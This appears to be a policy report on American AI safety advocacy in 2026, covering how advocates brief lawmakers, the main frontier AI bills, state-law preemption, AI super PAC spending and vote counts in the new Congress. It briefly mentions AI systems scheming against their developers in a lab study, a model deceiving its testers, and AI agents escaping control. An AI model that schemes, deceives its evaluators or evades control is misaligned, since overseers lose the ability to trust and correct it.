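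The answers the members heard didn't settle much either. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he still wanted the government to fund serious safety research. A member who left such a meeting unsure how large the danger was could still support that research.

### How to run a meeting

The accounts agree on a basic procedure for briefing a lawmaker or staff member. Only its use of stories and facts has any experimental support, and the rest comes from advocates' experience.

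1. Find out what the member already works on.
2. Explain the background in plain language.
3. Describe one concrete case.
4. Make one specific request.
5. Leave a short document and follow up.
6. Give every party the same message.

Preparation helps the advocate choose a request that the member can grant. García Martínez reads official transcripts of what parliamentarians have said, and *Talking to Congress*, a project for AI Safety Camp, recommends knowing a legislator's priorities. For a member of Congress, the advocate can use the profile described earlier, which covers committee seats, past bills and stated concerns.

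The advocate starts the meeting with background because most lawmakers need it. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Someone with so little experience will find a warning about superintelligence absurd unless the advocate first explains how companies train AI systems and why they can't fully predict the results.

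García Martínez also prefers to begin with who has issued the warning, and shows the list of scientists and executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Otherwise, a lawmaker told that AI could kill everyone has only a stranger's word for it. This opening needs care in Congress, because warnings from company chiefs failed with conservatives in the Engagious dial tests. When a lawmaker suspects the executives of hype, she points to academic scientists and to employees who gave up money to speak out. Starting with those scientists and employees may be better.

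One case is usually enough for a briefing. Lawmakers have to explain their position to colleagues and constituents, and they forget technical arguments that sounded convincing in the meeting. García Martínez has used a laboratory study of AI systems that schemed against their developers, but an American advocate could now use the attack on Hugging Face. The email experiment gives no reason to choose between a story and expert information, so it makes sense to tell the story and bring a supporting fact sheet.

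The request matters because a lawmaker who accepts the argument may feel helpless. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises the next step earlier. In December 2026, for example, an advocate could ask a House member to cosponsor Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill if they reintroduce it in January. The advocate should also decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and which the member may change.

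PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* outlines a meeting of about 30 minutes, with five for introductions and ten for the issue, including a personal story and what lawmakers can do. It would be sensible to add a question during the introductions, because the lawmaker's answer may reveal a concern the advocate hadn't planned to mention.

Advocates disagree about how much written material to leave with legislators. Wagstaff recommends a one-page policy brief, ideally delivered in person. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* contains four pages for congressional offices, covering who is worried, how fast AI is improving, how systems have misbehaved and what the government could do. A single page is more likely to reach the legislator, and staff can ask for the other three pages.

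An office that doesn't reply after a meeting hasn't necessarily said no. García Martínez follows up repeatedly and politely because busy offices tend to deal with whatever is at the top of the inbox, and some parliamentarians have thanked her for the reminder. It also helps if advocates record what each office does next, counting actions such as cosponsoring a bill, asking a question at a hearing or introducing a colleague as progress, but not thanks or interested nodding.

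Giving every party the same message is partly a matter of honesty. It is also practical, because staff in different offices talk to each other, and a Republican who learns that Democrats heard a different story will stop trusting the source. The rule still allows different examples. García Martínez chooses explanations to suit the person she is talking to, while keeping the same account of the danger.

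In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy went beyond changing its examples and rewrote its model bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on a government bureaucracy. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that the choice of policy tool helped determine whether state bills split the parties. The center could do this without telling Republicans that AI was less dangerous, and it could show Democrats the same text. Some Democrats would presumably have preferred the stronger agency, so an advocate should be ready to explain why the bill no longer includes it.

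## From agreement to votes: bills, party leaders and campaign money

Sponsoring a bill publicly commits a member of Congress to a particular rule, which a friendly meeting with an advocate does not. In 2026 the main proposals on frontier AI came from four groups of legislators. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave their reasons in their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar gave theirs in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Jay Obernolte explained his and Lori Trahan's bill in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a draft with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and described it in statements that Semafor's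 Gold (2026) quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

| Proposal | What it would do | A reason in the sponsors' words | Supporters | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Make developers of advanced AI take part in an Energy Department testing program | "significant risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties" | Hawley (R), with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote, September 2026 |
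| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control" | Sanders (I) in the Senate; Casar (D) in the House, with Yassamin Ansari (D) among the original backers | Sent to committees in both chambers, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports from large developers, and override state laws on AI development for three years | "protect Americans from catastrophic risk, provide developers with clear rules of the road" | Obernolte (R), with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors | Sent to House committees, July 2026 |
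| Senate Commerce draft | Require tests for biological and nuclear risks | "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems" | Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Text still unreleased in mid-September 2026 |

None of these had become law by early December. The three introduced bills will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

### What the sponsors agreed to

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to give the Energy Department a model's code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released an advanced system without taking part in the testing program would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a system that had deceived its testers. The department would recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days of the bill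 becoming law.

The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would only let the department propose nationalization, although *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, claimed that the department could nationalize the technology if it judged a disaster likely enough.

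Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version of his bill would also halt the training and modification of systems above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

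The sponsors' summary, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people in many areas is a less demanding standard than outperforming them at nearly everything, and some existing models might meet it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

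Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act that same day. Their bill also responds to AI agents that escape control, but with voluntary guidelines for organizations that use such agents, according to Common Dreams.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Its sponsors present it differently to different audiences. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed American leadership and freedom for startups in his office's *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*. Roll Call reported that Trahan told the Pro-Human AI Assembly the bill should "just be the start" and would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see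 it".

The public might see less than Trahan suggested. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would exempt the outside assessors' reports to the government from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It would also protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits over the harms they assess. Companies may share more if they know their secrets are safe, but voters would have to trust the government to act on the reports.

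All three bipartisan proposals appeal to security or catastrophic risk. None is based on human dignity, although Trahan used that argument in her speech. Only Sanders attacked "Big Tech oligarchs" when he presented his bill. This is some evidence that warnings about security and catastrophe can attract sponsors from both parties to proposals for testing. But the sponsors gave several reasons at once, and any one of them might have been enough.

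### Why cosponsors are a weak test of persuasion

Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI since 2023. Blumenthal cosponsored the testing bill from the day Hawley introduced it, according to the U.S. Senate's record, so his support doesn't show that a new argument persuaded him. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn joined them in March 2026. That was four months before the attack on Hugging Face. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed only Blumenthal and Blackburn as cosponsors.

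A sponsor may also choose cosponsors to make a bill look balanced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill started with three Republicans and three Democrats, an even split that was probably deliberate. We therefore can't tell from this list how many other members would have joined if asked.

Legislators risk little by cosponsoring a bill that is unlikely to reach the floor. The FRONTIER Act's supporters may also want it for opposite reasons, the kind of "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues warned about. Their disagreement would become visible only when someone proposed an amendment.

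The absence of a name from a bill's list of cosponsors can also mislead. Cruz did not cosponsor Hawley's bill, but he was working on one of his own. A vote against the wishes of a member's own party leaders would be better evidence of persuasion. So would a signature on a discharge petition, which can force a bill onto the House floor if 218 members sign.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

The Senate's most lopsided vote on AI was about preempting state laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. Republicans were passing it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Cruz therefore proposed that the Senate version deny states that passed AI laws access to $42 billion in broadband funds, Reason reports.

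Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the effort to remove the provision. Blackburn said it would let "Big Tech" "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her phrase covered parents worried about chatbots, artists worried about imitations of their work, and Republicans who distrusted technology companies for political reasons. Other Republicans objected on states' rights grounds, since many of the laws at risk came from Republican legislatures. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

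Senators opposed preemption less strongly than the vote count suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and supporters gain little by going on record for a provision that is sure to lose.

The vote was also not about superintelligence. A senator could vote to keep a state law on deepfakes while believing that superintelligence was impossible, or that American companies should build it first. The vote created no test for frontier models and left states free to regulate or not. Senators could vote no for different reasons, but to pass a law on superintelligence, they would have to agree on what companies must do, who checks and what happens to violators.

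### Preemption after July 2025

Donald Trump kept pressing for federal preemption of state AI laws. On 18 November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and asked Congress to put it in the annual defense bill, which some Republicans tried and failed to do. On 11 December he signed an executive order that made certain broadband funds depend on whether a state's laws conflicted with his AI Action Plan. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and local governments' own use of AI.

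The exemptions covered two of the subjects that had caused Trump the most trouble with Republicans. But an executive order can't create a national standard by itself, as this one acknowledged. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted a bill to reach the president's desk "as expeditiously as possible", according to Axios. Republicans disagreed about how far the bill should go on children's safety, copyright and data centers.

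The FRONTIER Act's preemption provision is narrower. It would apply to state laws on AI development, last three years instead of ten, and come with federal duties for the companies. Even so, Roll Call reported that it has put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. AP reported that legislators still had not settled the question in December.

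Preemption of state AI laws may be the most valuable thing Democrats can offer in a negotiation, because Trump and much of the industry want it, but it would be hard to reverse. If Congress blocked state laws in return for a weak federal standard, frontier developers could face fewer rules than before. Two new House members, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, each wrote a sweeping state AI law and have reason to resist such a trade.

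### What the president objects to

Trump has supported some uses of government power over AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then banned federal agencies from contracting with the company, and his defense secretary had it labeled a supply chain risk, according to Reason. In September, Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the federal government "by an extremely wide margin, the most aggressive regulator" of AI in the world.

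Trump objects to rules that might slow the industry. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures on national security risks. A bill requiring a license would directly contradict the order. Hawley has tried to present his testing bill as compatible with what the administration already does, telling Roll Call that he would like "to put a little more process around it". That would let Trump support the bill without admitting a mistake, but there is no sign that he has accepted the argument.

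Trump's opposition also affects members who privately agree with an advocate. A Republican who votes for an AI bill that Trump has attacked risks facing a Trump-endorsed challenger in the next primary. Advocates therefore need either an argument persuasive enough to make that risk worthwhile or a request that Trump will tolerate.

### Committee chairs and party leaders

Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which unanimously approved their bill on AI companions. Their testing bill went to the Commerce Committee instead. As of June, Blackburn was the only one of that committee's 28 members who had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter. Chemical Facility Security News had suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might win the bill some attention, but by September the sponsors were asking the Senate's leaders for a vote.

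Cruz, who chaired the committee, focused on the draft with Klobuchar and Thune. Gold's sources called it the only bill with a chance before 2027. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was its strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself. Companies that warn about AI risk can therefore disagree about the remedy, and a legislator who wants the industry's approval has to choose between them.

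Democrats will choose the committee chairs in January, and Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would normally replace Cruz as chair. She was not part of his talks in September and wants independent testing and strong federal standards, so a draft written by Republican leaders and one Democrat will probably need changes to satisfy her. Those changes could lose some of the Republican votes that made the draft look viable.

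In the House, Mike Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI. But Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Gottheimer, by contrast, co-chairs a Democratic commission that plans to develop policy with AI companies. Jeffries will have to decide whether to spend the House's time on a bill that some Republican senators might accept or one that his party's progressives prefer.

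### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state ones. It raised $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First supports stricter oversight. One of its groups, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News examined the records. Both networks recruited leaders and supported candidates from both parties.

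| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Average spending per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |

The first four rows are taken or calculated from figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The averages are each network's total spending divided by its number of candidates. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI, so the success rates don't show that it was more persuasive. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit counted.

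### What the advertisements talked about

Leading the Future's first advertisement for a candidate, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober in a Republican primary in Texas. According to CNN's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and praised "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China, but did not mention AI directly. Leading the Future presumably thought Republican primary voters would care more about loyalty to Trump and competition with China than about AI policy.

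Leading the Future (2025) announced its advertisements by promising national rules that would "create jobs for American workers" and protect families, appealing to some of the same concerns about work and children that its opponents use. By the election, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, which gave the industry even less reason to mention AI in its advertisements.

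Some Democrats ran openly against data centers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, names Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin. Rutinel made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign. His race comes closest to a test of AI regulation as an election issue, but Democrats gained seats across the country, so he might have won without campaigning on the law.

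### Results in contested races

The networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), the attacks at first seemed to boost Bores, who had been far from the front of the field. He lost even though the pro-regulation side spent more, but the result doesn't show whether the $8 million decided the race.

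Other contested races mostly went against the industry's candidates:

- In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future and a closely linked group had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on who did the counting.
- In Montana and North Carolina, two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, lost despite the network's support, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.
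- In Florida, Democratic Representative Jared Moskowitz won after the network spent more than $300,000 on him in the primaries.

Public First helped elect Rutinel and Wiener and helped Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a primary against a more progressive opponent. Several Republicans it supported lost, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Those losses matter because the new Congress has plenty of Democrats and a safety bill will mostly need Republican votes.

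Neither network tested its message much in November. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The losses in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina are therefore better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of voters punishing candidates for their AI donors.

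Campaign money can also influence legislators who never face an attack. A Republican in a safe seat may decide not to sponsor a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028. Public First can offer a nervous member some protection, but opponents will point out that its money comes largely from another AI company.

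### Counting votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have 56 senators, including two independents who vote with them, and Republicans will have 44, according to Profile.ru's *демократы довели большинство в палате представителей США до максимума с 1990 года*. In the House, Democrats have won 260 seats, and two Louisiana races go to runoffs on 12 December, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). If every member votes and no Democrat defects, a bill would need this many Republicans:

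| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto. That is about one in six House Republicans. In the Senate they would need one Republican in four, so an override would probably be harder there.

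Every Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Defections are likely on the more ambitious requests. Mark Warner had already rejected the data center moratorium, and a ban on superintelligence would burden companies more than the moratorium would. If five Democratic senators opposed the ban, its supporters would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

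A modest bill could realistically win the votes of four Republican senators. Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy have all sponsored or cosponsored mandatory safety measures, and Cruz and Thune were negotiating another. But the five have not supported the same text, and Kennedy said that his colleagues had no appetite for regulation. Getting 11 Republican votes would take at least six more senators willing to defy Trump.

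Wiblin, who wants Congress to slow AI development, gives the most detailed public estimate of what could pass. His estimate is based on judgment, not a count of promised votes.

| Request | Wiblin's estimate | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for model weights | Among measures that might get 70 to 90 senators | Members of both parties fear Chinese theft |
| Stronger chip export controls | Probably a majority in both parties | A House committee backed one such bill 42–2 |
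| Whistleblower protection, incident reports and kill switches | Possibly a supermajority, but less certain | Kill-switch bills have Republican sponsors, but Rand Paul blocked one |
| Rules strong enough to slow the AI race | No supermajority yet | Trump and Johnson both oppose a slowdown |

Wiblin thinks some AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. The draft on weapons risks by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune is the most plausible candidate, because two Republican leaders helped write it. He gives no estimate for a permanent ban on superintelligence, but if slowing the AI race can't yet win support from two-thirds of Congress, a ban almost certainly can't either.

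A bill that passes the Senate with 70 votes might still not get the 67 needed to override a veto. A Republican who supports the bill while Trump is undecided may refuse to vote against him after he rejects it. Advocates who count votes should therefore ask each Republican office whether the senator would vote for the bill and whether they would vote to override a veto.

Advocates can also try to attach a measure to legislation the president has strong reasons to sign. Congress has to pass 12 spending bills each year to fund the government, and NPR notes that Democrats will need Republican votes for them. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office he expects to oversee AI. The annual defense bill is another option, although Trump vetoed one in December 2020 and Congress had to override him. Supporters of preemption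 can use the same bills, as they tried to in 2025, so advocates will need to check the final text for provisions they oppose as well as those they requested.
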